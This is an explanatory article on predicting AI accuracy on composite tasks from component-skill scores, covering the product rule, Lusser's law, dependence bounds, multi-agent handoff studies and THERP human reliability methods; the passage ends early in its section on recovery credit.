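# Predicting accuracy on composite tasks from accuracy on their component skills

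## Composite tasks, component skills and the forecasting problem

Most work that people give AI systems has several parts, but many tests measure one part at a time. Forecasting composite performance means estimating how often a system will complete a whole task from how often it completes the parts. It is part of AI evaluation, the practice of measuring what AI systems can do, and it borrows from reliability engineering, which studies how often machines and their operators fail.

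A transport firm gives a language-model office assistant a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries in US gallons and asks for one cell showing the March total in litres. The assistant has to find the right rows and column, convert gallons to litres, and write a formula that adds up the deliveries. Suppose the firm had earlier tested it on 100 short exercises in each skill, and it got 95 right on reading tables, 90 on converting units and 80 on writing formulas. How often will it get a job like the March total right?

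The three scores do not determine that. Multiplying them gives about 68%, the usual first guess, but it depends on assumptions that the exercises cannot check. Reading errors and formula errors may occur on the same messy spreadsheets, in which case fewer jobs fail than if the errors occurred independently. The assistant may convert units reliably when the prompt asks for nothing else, but leave the conversion out when it also has to write a formula. None of the exercises covered putting the conversion inside the formula exactly once. Connecting the results of the parts in this way is the composition step.

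### Components, composites and scores

A component is a part of a task that an evaluator can test separately. A composite is a task that needs two or more components, done together or in sequence. The evaluator partly chooses where to divide components, since "reading a table" could be split into finding the column and finding the rows. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) builds composites out of small operations, such as putting a word in upper case or naming a country's capital. It treats these operations as a convenient set to build from, not as the smallest units of what a model computes.

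*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) defines a task as a distribution of instances, each an input paired with its correct output. For sorting, the input could be a random list of whole numbers, and the output is the same list in order. Each attempt scores one if it matches the correct output and zero if it does not, and accuracy is the average of these scores. So an assistant that scores 90% on one mix of unit conversions could get a different score on a mix with more obscure units.

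Standalone accuracy is how often a system does a component correctly when the component is the whole test. In-composite accuracy is how often it does the same component correctly as part of a composite. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) works with strings of digits, which makes the difference easy to see. Let skill A move every digit one place to the left, with the first digit going to the end, and let skill B swap neighbouring digits in pairs. Skill A turns 26647378 into 66473782, and skill B then turns that into 66747328. The paper defines two probabilities:

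P_A = Pr[ f([A], x) = T_A(x) ]

C_A→B = Pr[ f([A][B], x) = T_B(T_A(x)) ]

Here x is the starting string, T_A and T_B are the correct transformations, and f is the model's output when it receives the skills in square brackets followed by the string. P_A is the standalone accuracy of A, and C_A→B is the accuracy of the composite. The in-composite accuracy of A is a third quantity, the share of two-skill runs in which the model does the shift correctly. An evaluator can measure it only if the output, or some written working, shows whether the shift happened.

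Accuracy on a composite task depends on how the task is scored as well as on the component skills. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and each piece of scoring logic a grader. In one example, a customer-service agent handles a refund, and the graders check, among other things, that it verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. A trial that skips the identity check could still pass under weighted scoring, where the combined score has to reach a threshold, but would fail under binary scoring, where every grader must pass.

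Under the binary rule, called conjunctive scoring, a composite counts as correct only if every component is correct. This suits tasks where a nearly correct answer is useless, as is usually the case with a fuel total. The score can differ greatly from an average over components. For example, ten outputs with ten requirements each might meet 90 of the 100 requirements. The conjunctive score is zero if every output misses one requirement, but 90% if nine outputs are perfect and the tenth misses all ten.

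### Chains and simultaneous demands

Components can combine in two basic ways. In a chain, each step uses the result of the one before. The digit example is a chain, and so is most of the fuel job. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) writes a chain of T steps as a single function,

f(x) = f_T ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1(x),

which means: apply f_1 to the input, apply f_2 to what comes out, and carry on to f_T. Order usually matters. Swapping the digits of 26647378 before shifting them gives 24637876, not 66747328.

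When demands are simultaneous, one output has to satisfy all of them, and there is no intermediate result to pass along. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, give the example of a news summary that must be in bullet points and under 100 words. They call this type "And". They use "Chain" a little more loosely than the definition above, for tasks done in sequence whether or not a later one needs the earlier one's output. They also describe "Selection", where the instruction contains a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and otherwise in Chinese. This works much like a short chain, because the model has to judge the condition before it can follow the right branch.

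In a chain of steps, an early mistake changes the input to later steps. If the assistant reads the February column by mistake, it may convert and add the figures flawlessly and still produce a useless number. When a task makes several demands at once, meeting one can make it harder to meet another, as when the word limit leaves no room for a point that the summary should cover.

Published scores can understate in-composite accuracy. When an earlier task in a chain fails, Wen and colleagues mark every question about the later tasks as failed. This makes sense if the aim is to reward usable results, but it lowers the apparent accuracy of later steps, some of which may have been correct given their inputs. To measure the accuracy of the steps themselves, an evaluator would have to check each one against its actual input. Real jobs often mix the two structures. For example, the fuel formula comes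 at the end of a chain, and it must also be in the right cell and use the right unit.

### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model assigns 44% to "all" and 33% to "the" after the opening "So long and thanks for". To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a temperature above zero makes each pick a weighted random draw, while at zero the software should always pick the most likely token, so identical requests should give identical answers.

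Repeated runs of a language model on the same input often give different outputs. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can slightly alter the rounding in the arithmetic. A tiny numerical difference is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes most of the variation to batch size changing with server load. Providers also sometimes replace a model with a newer version under the same name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. The differences matter most for agents, systems that take many actions in a row using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how two runs that differ early can end up pursuing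 different solutions, because each action becomes part of the input for the next.

A success rate is therefore a property of repeated attempts, and evaluators have more than one way to summarise them. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate it for a task by running the system m times, counting c successes, and computing

pass@K = 1 − C(m − c, K) / C(m, K),

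where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible K-run samples that contain no success. With three successes in ten runs and K = 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 is about 53%, against 30% for a single attempt. They then average over tasks. Pass@K is the relevant figure when something can pick out the good attempt, such as a set of software tests. A customer who gets only one answer cares about pass@1, or about a stricter measure, written pass^k, which is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

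A model can also complete a composite task in more than one way. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. For the fuel job, it might write down the March figures, then their total in gallons, then the total in litres, with each line available as input for the next. "Chain" here refers to the written reasoning, and a model can also use chain of thought on simultaneous demands. Latent reasoning has no written steps. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes it as multi-step inference carried out entirely in the model's hidden state, the arrays of numbers that the network computes to produce its next token. To test for latent reasoning, Hagendorff (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, had models indicate the solution to a problem through the language of the first token of their reply, which left no room for written reasoning.

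An evaluator can also split the composite task across separate calls, using one call for the first component and passing its output to a second. *When Skills Fail to Compose* does this for comparison with a single call. A composite accuracy means little unless it is reported with the arrangement used, whether a single call or separate ones.

### Why nobody can test every combination

Evaluators need to predict accuracy on composite tasks because there are too many composites to test directly. The number of ways to choose k components from a list of n is n! / (k!(n − k)!), which grows quickly. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs and 75,287,520 sets of five. Running 100 trials of each set of five, enough to estimate its success rate to within about ten percentage points, would take about 7.5 billion runs for each model. These counts ignore order and repetition. If order matters and skills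 can repeat, 100 skills can form 10 billion different five-step chains.

One hundred skills is also a short list. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), whose *SKILL-MIX* test asks for short texts that combine randomly chosen skills, point out that 1,000 skills yield more than a trillion sets of five. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) assumes tens of thousands of elementary skills and argues that the four-way combinations are too numerous for all of them to appear in a model's training data. With 10,000 skills, there are about 416 trillion such combinations.

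Actual test sets cover a small fraction of the possible combinations. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* includes 53 simple tasks and 38 composites, although 53 tasks can form 1,378 pairs. Some pairs don't make a sensible task, such as translating the first letter of a word into French, so the raw counts overstate the problem somewhat, but exhaustive testing would still be impractical. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) think it highly likely that a system in real use will face combinations of demands that no test included (*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*).

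### What a forecast might be for

"How well will it do?" covers at least three separate questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

The simplest forecast is the success rate across some class of composite tasks. The transport firm needs this to decide whether the assistant saves more time than its errors waste.

A manager deciding which jobs to give an assistant needs to know which composite tasks it will fail. Suppose a forecaster predicts 70% success on each of ten kinds of spreadsheet job, and the assistant always succeeds on seven kinds and always fails on three. The forecast is exactly right on average but doesn't help the manager choose between jobs. Prunty and colleagues make a related point with a high jumper. A coach who knows that an athlete can clear two metres can predict what will happen at three. Knowing only that the athlete cleared 85% of past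 attempts doesn't allow that prediction, because it leaves out how high the bars were. They concede that the analogy is simplistic. It involves only one kind of demand, whereas a composite task makes several at once.

Predicting which tasks an agent tends to fail is also different from predicting which attempt will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that the same agent tried ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If every run of the easier task gets a risk rating of 0.1 and every run of the harder task gets 0.9, then across all twenty runs, a randomly chosen failed run will have a higher rating than a randomly chosen successful one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. Within either task, all the ratings are the same, so the figure drops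 to 50%, which is no better than chance. Ratings like these could help someone decide which task to give the agent, but not whether to stop a run already under way.

The way a composite task fails also affects whether anyone notices. If the assistant writes a broken formula, the spreadsheet shows an error and somebody fixes it. If it adds up the gallons correctly but labels the total "litres", the figure is too small by a factor of almost four and may go into a report unnoticed. Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow identifiable task demands can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, because people can add checks where they expect failures.

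A conjunctive score gives both of the assistant's mistakes the same zero, so an evaluator has to look at the wrong answers to tell such failures apart. Test design can make this easier. In the digit tasks, an output that matches skill B applied to the original string suggests that the model skipped skill A, although it does not show what happened inside the model. For its comparison of one call with two, *When Skills Fail to Compose* uses only digit strings on which the candidate outputs all differ. On a string like 44444444, a model that skipped the shift would still give the correct answer.

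## The product rule for tasks in which every step must succeed

The first guess of 68% for the fuel job is a product baseline, the composite accuracy that comes from multiplying the components' standalone accuracies (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80). Engineers make the same calculation for a series system, a machine that works only if every one of its parts works. If part i works with probability p_i, and the parts fail independently of one another, the whole machine works with probability

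p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n,

or p^n when all n parts are equally reliable. The result falls quickly as n grows:

| Number of steps | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.0% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 4.9% | 74.1% |

The chance of completing the task falls to one half after about 7 steps with a per-step accuracy of 0.9, 69 steps with 0.99 and 693 steps with 0.999. Cutting the failure rate per step by a factor of ten allows a task roughly ten times as long with the same chance of success. An error in the estimate of p also has a larger effect on longer tasks. An assistant that gets 95 of 100 exercises right could easily have a true accuracy of 93% or 97%, and its chance of completing 20 steps would be 23% in the first case and 54% in the second.

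Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, used this arithmetic to explain why missiles failed so often. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time, and one with 300 works 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated how reliable the components must be for a missile to match piloted aircraft, which air forces generally accepted would abort about 5% of their missions. Each component could fail only about 1% of the time in a missile with five major components, and only 0.1% of the time in one with 50.

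### How much of Lusser's law is Lusser's

Engineers often call the formula Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, a German engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War. In the usual story, as told by Høyland and Rausand (1994) in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s all failed, although the builders had taken care over the quality of the parts. The team then called in Lusser, whom they call "a mathematician", as a consultant, and he quickly derived the product law.

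Some of the details look wrong. Høyland and Rausand place the V-1 in Wernher von Braun's group, but EBSCO's *German V-1 and V-2 Weapons Are Deployed* names Fritz Gosslau as head of the development team and credits Lusser with designing the aircraft. If Lusser designed it, he probably didn't join the project as an outside mathematician. A textbook on the website Technocrazed gives another version, taken from the reliability writer Bazovsky. In that account, the designers first assumed that the missile would be as reliable as its weakest component, then took the average of the components' reliabilities, and finally got help from a mathematician named Erich Pieruschka. For the fuel job, the designers' first two methods give 80% and 88%, and the product rule gives 68%.

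Mathematicians had been multiplying the probabilities of independent events since the eighteenth century, so Lusser did not invent the mathematics. It is unclear who on the V-1 project first applied it to missile parts. Lusser's reputation probably owes much to his later career in the United States. According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, he ran the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, an army missile centre in Alabama, in the mid-1950s. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* describes him as one of the first to see that reliability engineering had to be a separate discipline.

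By then other researchers were already studying the rule's assumptions. *Failure of Complex Equipment* (1953) derives the consequences of assuming that equipment fails when, and only when, one of its parts fails, and that each part fails independently of the others. Neither assumption is reliable for AI systems.

### From conditional probabilities to the product

There is an exact formula for the chance that every component goes right, and it needs no assumptions. Write C_i for the event that the system does component i correctly inside the composite. The conditional probability of C_2 given C_1 is, by definition,

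P(C_2 | C_1) = P(C_1 and C_2) / P(C_1),

so P(C_1 and C_2) = P(C_1) × P(C_2 | C_1). Applying the definition again for each further component gives the chain rule:

P(all correct) = P(C_1) × P(C_2 | C_1) × P(C_3 | C_1, C_2) × … × P(C_n | C_1, …, C_{n−1}).

For the fuel job, the terms of the chain rule are the chance of reading the right cells, the chance of converting correctly given a correct reading, and the chance of writing a correct formula given that both earlier steps were right. The firm's exercises tested each skill alone, so they measured none of these chances. Five conditions must hold before the exercise scores can replace these terms and their product can be taken as the composite accuracy.

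The product rule assumes that each component is as accurate inside the composite task as it is alone. Suppose the assistant converts units correctly in 90% of short exercises but only 60% of the time when it also has to write a formula, and gets the formula right 80% of the time in both cases. The product baseline is 72% (0.9 × 0.8), but if the errors are independent, the assistant completes only 48% of the jobs (0.6 × 0.8).

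Missile engineers had the same difficulty with their laboratory tests. *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability* (1954) concludes that no practical laboratory test could cover the mixture of stresses on a missile, and that useful estimates had to come from flying whole missiles. Carhart's example of how much context can matter is the V-2, Germany's wartime ballistic missile. It worked 75 or 80% of the time in combat, but only 32 of 68 postwar firings in the United States succeeded.

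The product rule also requires errors on the different steps to be independent. Suppose the assistant reads the table correctly on 80 of 100 spreadsheets and writes the formula correctly on 80 of the same 100. The product rule gives a baseline of 64%. With these same component accuracies, 80 jobs succeed if both kinds of error occur on the same 20 messy spreadsheets, but only 60 succeed if the two kinds never occur on the same spreadsheet.

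The composition step can also fail when every component is right. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, train small models on answers assembled from easier subproblems. In one task, the procedure adds long numbers by splitting them into blocks and joining the block sums. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are both correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405 because the joining rule ignores the carry. If the right-hand blocks are random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99, 49.5% of cases need a carry. Even with perfect block addition, composite accuracy would then be about 50%, compared with a product baseline of 100%.

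The product rule holds only if a job needs every component to be right and no error is corrected along the way. Suppose a job passes with any two of three components right, and each is right 80% of the time, independently. Then 90% of jobs pass, while the product rule predicts 51%. Errors can also cancel. If the fuel spreadsheet has a second column already in litres, an assistant that reads that column by mistake and then forgets to convert will report the right total.

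Deliberate checking is a more common form of repair. Suppose the assistant drafts a correct formula 70% of the time and redrafts until a checker accepts the result. The checker accepts 90% of correct formulas and 30% of wrong ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that such a check multiplies the odds of a correct result by the ratio of the two acceptance rates, here 3. The odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1, so the accepted formula is correct 87.5% of the time.

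Finally, the list of components must be complete. The firm tested three skills, but the job also requires putting the formula in the right cell. If the assistant does that correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, the 68% falls to 62%. Such omissions can be large. Carhart attributes 23 of the 36 failures in the American V-2 firings to the launch phase and the other 13 to the motor and steering, so a forecaster who had tested only motors and steering would have missed most of the failures.

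Working engineers often left such conditions unstated. Research Triangle Institute's *Practical Reliability, Volume IV*, written for NASA, notes that "independence among items is liberally assumed", that most predictions treat an item as simply good or bad, and that they omit the people who operate the equipment. It gives a rule of thumb for accuracy: with a fair amount of historical data and equipment that was not too new or complex, an experienced analyst could expect the actual mean time between failures to be between half and twice the predicted value. If the failure rate is constant, a predicted 90% chance of completing a mission without failure could turn out to be anything from 81% to 95%.

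### What remains without independence

An evaluator can drop the independence assumption and still limit the possible answers. The composite cannot succeed more often than its least accurate component, since every success of the whole includes a success of that component. In the other direction, the share of runs with at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the components' error rates, and it reaches that sum only if no two errors ever fall on the same run. Together these give

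max(0, p_1 + … + p_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_n).

If four components are each right 75% of the time, their accuracies sum to 3 and the floor is 3 − 3 = 0. The product is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, and the ceiling is 0.75. Both extremes are possible. Over 100 jobs, the first component could fail on jobs 1 to 25, the second on jobs 26 to 50, the third on jobs 51 to 75, and the fourth on jobs 76 to 100, so every job would have exactly one error and none would succeed. Or all four could fail on the same 25 jobs, leaving 75 successes.

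*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the same four components to show that the floor is often useless. It is zero whenever the average accuracy is 1 − 1/n or less. With more accurate components, the range between floor and ceiling is narrower, and the product lies close to the floor. Ten components at 0.99 have a floor of 0.90, a product of 0.904 and a ceiling of 0.99. Dependence between components this accurate can lower the composite's accuracy only slightly below the product, but can raise it well above.

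For the fuel job, the floor is 65% and the ceiling is 80%. If the assistant completes only 50% of real jobs, no pattern of dependence among components with those three accuracies can explain the result, so some other assumption must have failed. Perhaps a component was less accurate in context, or the list left out a step.

Testing components in pairs narrows the range further. Suppose components A, B and C each succeed on 60% of runs, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The 60% of runs where A succeeds include the 46.5% where B also succeeds and the 46.5% where C also succeeds. These two groups must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of runs, where all three succeed. The accuracy on the whole task is therefore between 33% and 46.5%, while multiplying the single accuracies would give 21.6%.

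Bhardwaj and colleagues applied a general version of this method to four copies of one model that attempted the same 717 tasks. From the success rates of single copies and pairs, they calculated that all four succeeded on between 50.8% and 55.7% of the tasks. Adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%, and the observed share was 53.3%. Allowing for sampling error lowered the guaranteed minimum to 24.6% using pairs and 41.2% using groups of three as well. The pair and group rates came from the same runs as the observed share, so the results do not show how accurate a forecast would be if the pairs were tested on other tasks.

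### Dependence, backups and mixed difficulty

Positive dependence means that successes, and failures, of components occur together more often than chance would produce. It helps a system that needs every component and harms one that relies on backups. For two components,

P(both succeed) = p_1 p_2 + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) + c

where c is the covariance between the two successes, which is zero under independence and positive under positive dependence. The same c appears in both lines. Whatever dependence adds to the chance that both succeed, it also adds to the chance that both fail.

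Carhart proposed fitting a missile with two guidance systems, each 75% reliable, so that one could take over if the other failed. If their failures were independent, both would fail only 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, and reliability would rise to 94%. With c = 0.10, both fail about 16% of the time and reliability is only 84%. If the two systems always fail together, reliability stays at 75%. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page for reliability software, gives a physical reason to doubt independence, since a shock during handling or transport loads both units at once.

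An AI agent that reviews another agent's work is a backup in this sense, and so is a second attempt at a failed task. Analysts of human error use explicit dependence rules for equivalent cases, such as one operator checking another.

Averaging over easy and hard items can create positive dependence even if the errors on any given item are independent. Suppose each component of a job succeeds every time on clean spreadsheets and 80% of the time on messy ones. With equal numbers of each, every component averages 90%. A job with ten such components always succeeds on a clean spreadsheet and succeeds 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time on a messy one. Overall, 55% of jobs succeed, but multiplying the average accuracies gives 0.9¹⁰ = 35%. A forecaster can avoid this error by multiplying within each kind of spreadsheet first and then averaging.

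Averaging can also make the baseline too high. If the assistant reads typed tables perfectly and scanned ones 60% of the time, but writes formulas correctly on 60% of typed tables and all scanned ones, both skills average 80%. The baseline is then 64%, but only 60% of jobs of either kind succeed. On long tasks, a mixture of easy and hard cases can also make the failure rate appear to decline as the work goes on.

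### Splitting the difference into two factors

When composite accuracy differs from the product baseline, an evaluator who has scored the components inside the composite can separate two kinds of cause:

composite accuracy / product baseline = (composite accuracy / product of in-composite accuracies) × (product of in-composite accuracies / product baseline).

The fraction on the far right can be called the context factor. It is below 1 if accuracy on the components falls when they are combined, and above 1 if it rises. The fraction before it, the joining factor, covers all other effects. Positive dependence and repaired errors push it above 1, while negative dependence, a faulty composition step or a missing component pushes it below 1.

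Suppose the fuel assistant's accuracy inside real jobs is 95% for reading, 72% for converting and 80% for formulas, and that it completes 60% of jobs. The product of the in-composite accuracies is 54.7%, so the context factor is 54.7/68.4 = 0.80 and the joining factor is 60/54.7 = 1.10. Their product is 0.88. Unit conversion has become much less accurate in context, but positive dependence has offset part of the loss. Someone who saw only the final 60% might conclude that the baseline was just slightly too high.

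This split is often possible in tests that give a model several instructions at once, because a grader can check each instruction separately. It is not possible when the only output is a total in a spreadsheet cell. The joining factor can equal 1 because two causes within it cancel out, so a value of 1 does not establish independence.

### Two agents in a handoff

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the quantities in the joining factor in a study of two agents. One agent did part of a task and passed it to the second, and the task succeeded only if both agents met their requirements. The tasks came from six generators of retail and financial work, such as applying a refund policy or screening names against a watchlist. Fixed code rather than a model scored every result. The team registered its hypotheses, sample sizes and main statistic before collecting the data.

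The first agent was always Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second was another copy of the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a model from a different company (Google's Gemma 3 12B). Each of the three pairings ran on 6,000 missions.

| Second agent | Product of the two agents' success rates | Missions where both succeeded | Missions where both failed, as a share of those where either failed |
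|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 38.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| Same company, smaller model | 29.9% | 48.1% | 73.6% |
| Different company | 39.2% | 58.3% | 79.4% |

When both agents were copies of one model, at least one failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. The joining factor was 59.7/38.1, or about 1.57. The study did not test the second agent alone, so the context factor is unknown.

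Bhardwaj and colleagues warn operators not to multiply reliabilities across components that share a model. The warning is sound for backups and reviewers, where multiplying would greatly overstate the protection. In the handoff, where both agents had to succeed, multiplying instead gave a figure about 22 points too low. Their theorem about positive dependence in series systems predicts an error in that direction.

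The last column of the table misleadingly suggests that a model from a different company is a worse partner than a smaller one from the same company. Ministral 8B failed on 51% of missions, often when the first agent had succeeded, and those solo failures lower the percentage. The odds ratio is less sensitive to differences in how often models fail. It compares the odds of the second agent failing when the first has failed with the odds when the first has succeeded. It was about 784 for two copies of one model, 131 for the same-company pair and 107 for the different-company pair. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so the results did not support the registered prediction that changing the company would reduce dependence further. The team discloses that it chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the data. On the statistic it had registered, two copies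 of the same model still showed more dependence than either other pair.

The design has other weaknesses. Swapping the second model changed both its identity and its ability, and the experiment cannot fully separate their effects. All the runs took place on one day, one arrangement after another, so a change at the provider could have affected only some arrangements. The main arms used fairly small models with replies capped at 160 tokens, and stronger agents on longer tasks may depend on each other to a different degree.

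A failed handoff can also make the second agent fail even if the two have no weaknesses in common. To isolate shared weaknesses, a side experiment gave each mission to three workers that never saw one another's output. Two copies of Mistral Small still failed together on 83 to 85% of the missions where either failed. Shared weaknesses therefore exist, at least when copies attempt the same task.

Inherited errors probably also matter a great deal in the handoff. In another 1,901 missions, the first agent was xAI's much stronger Grok 4.5, which failed less than 2% of the time. Mistral Small, again the second agent, failed on 5.9% of these missions, compared with 37.2% when the first agent was also Mistral Small. Better input would not have helped so much if Mistral Small had mostly been failing because its own part was too hard.

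The counts from those missions suggest that multiplying the first agent's success rate by the second agent's success rate after a correct handoff gives a better forecast for a chain. When Grok succeeded, the Mistral agent that followed it succeeded 95.7% of the time. Multiplying that by the 60.6% success rate of Mistral Small as first agent gives 58.0%, close to the observed 59.7%. Multiplying the two agents' overall success rates gave 38.1%, which is too low because the second agent's rate already includes failures caused by the first. A standalone test of a later step should therefore supply it with correct input. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two sets of missions were separate draws from the same generators and Grok's correct handoffs may have been clearer than Mistral's.

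## How human reliability analysis adjusts the product rule

Human reliability analysis (HRA) accounts for the people who operate equipment, whom predictions of equipment reliability mostly left out. An analyst divides a job into steps, estimates how often people get each step wrong, and combines the estimates into the probability that the whole job fails. *KRAIL* (2024) lists nuclear power, aviation and healthcare among the industries where this matters, and Chandler, Chang and colleagues (2006) wrote *Human Reliability Analysis Methods* to help NASA choose between techniques. The field's best-known handbook and its main tests come from nuclear power.

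The basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of errors people make on a step divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If operators turn the wrong switch 3 times in 1,000, the probability is 0.003 and the accuracy on that step is 99.7%.

### The steps of THERP

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) is best known from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which Sandia National Laboratories prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote a draft, and the final version followed in 1983. A companion manual, *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983), describes the analysis step by step.

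The analyst first visits the plant and has an operator talk through the task until the analyst could do it alone, or at least follow everything the operator does. The analyst then breaks the task into small units of behaviour and lists the likely errors in each. An operator can omit a unit or do it wrongly, for instance by selecting the wrong switch.

The result depends on how the analyst divides the task into units. In Bell and Swain's example, a procedure for a small loss of reactor coolant, the operator must throttle four valves in one step. The four switches are together and belong to the same written step, so the operator sees them as one task and will forget either all four or none. The analyst therefore includes one probability of omission instead of the four used in a naive product. Because a similar-looking switch is next to the last of the four, the analyst adds a separate probability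 that the operator throttles valves 2, 3 and 4 and then uses the wrong control. The control-room part of this procedure has 27 possible errors.

The analyst then draws the possible errors as an event tree. Each one is a fork, with success on the left and failure on the right, and the probability on each limb is conditional on the outcomes above it. The tree is a diagram of the chain rule for conditional probabilities. The analyst usually stops following a path at its first error, because the job then counts as failed.

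A second tree in the manual covers an operator working outside the control room. That job fails if the control room forgets to order it (A), or if the operator forgets any of three groups of valves and doors (B, C and D). With small letters for the corresponding successes, the failures on the tree add up to

P(failure) = A + aB + abC + abcD = 1 − abcd.

If A is 0.01 and the other three are 0.003 each, the job fails 1.9% of the time. This is the ordinary product rule applied to errors, and the remaining steps of THERP correct it.

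The nominal probabilities for the forks come from tables in the handbook. They assume a plant in normal operation, staff with at least six months in the job, adequate light and quiet, no protective clothing and an ideal level of stress. Most are extrapolations from similar tasks in other industries, and Bell and Swain say that the uncertainty ranges rest on judgement. The tables are also much better for following rules than for interpreting a situation or deciding what to do. Researchers later found this weakness when they compared predictions with the performance of real crews.

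### Stress, time and training

Analysts first correct for conditions that differ from the nominal ones, which they call performance shaping factors. Swain and Guttmann distinguish four levels of stress, from very low to extremely high, and give separate error estimates for novices and experienced staff. Other adjustments are less formal. If a plant's labels are very poor, Bell and Swain advise moving the error probability towards the top of its uncertainty range. If the nominal value is 0.003 and the range extends a factor of three either way, the adjusted value could be as high as about 0.009.

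If stress doubles all four error probabilities in the example, the job fails 3.8% of the time. When errors are rare, doubling every step's error rate roughly doubles the job's failure rate, so misjudging the effect of the general conditions by some factor makes the predicted failure rate wrong by nearly the same factor.

Time matters most where operators have to work out what is wrong. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, estimates the chance of a wrong diagnosis from a curve that relates it to the number of minutes the crew has. Where the curve is steep, a small change in the estimated time changes the error probability greatly.

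### Five levels of dependence

The second correction is for errors that occur together. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and the analyst chooses one based on how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing the second task once the first has failed, where k is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates these formulas, and the table applies them to two checks that each miss a fault 1% of the time.

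| Dependence | Chance that the second fails, given that the first failed | With k = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.060 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.151 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 0.0100 |

Under high dependence, the two checks both miss the same fault about 50 times as often as they would if independent. All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence and equals 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1.

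When a job needs both tasks to succeed, dependence instead raises the chance of success, but only slightly in this example. If each task still fails 1% of the time overall, high dependence raises that chance from 98.01% to 98.51%.

It is less clear where the values of a came from. Yang and Park report that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts went on using them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate them from student operators who performed a reactor startup on a simulator. (Professional operators made too few errors on it to be useful.) If the first action failed in w runs and both failed in m of those, then

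a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k)).

For the eight pairs of actions they list, a ranged from 20% to 100%. These results are preliminary and may be too high. Each estimate relies on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs, and the list leaves out pairs that never failed together. Yang and Park also set k at 0.001, a standard value for simple actions, although these students failed some steps far more often. For one pair, the students failed the later step in about 33% of runs. Setting k to 33% would lower the estimate of a from 53% to 30%, but 33% is probably too high because it includes errors that the earlier failure caused.

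### Credit for recovery

The last correction accounts for errors that somebody notices in time. Bell and Swain leave it until the end to save work, since there is no need to study how people might recover from a sequence of errors that is already too rare to matter.

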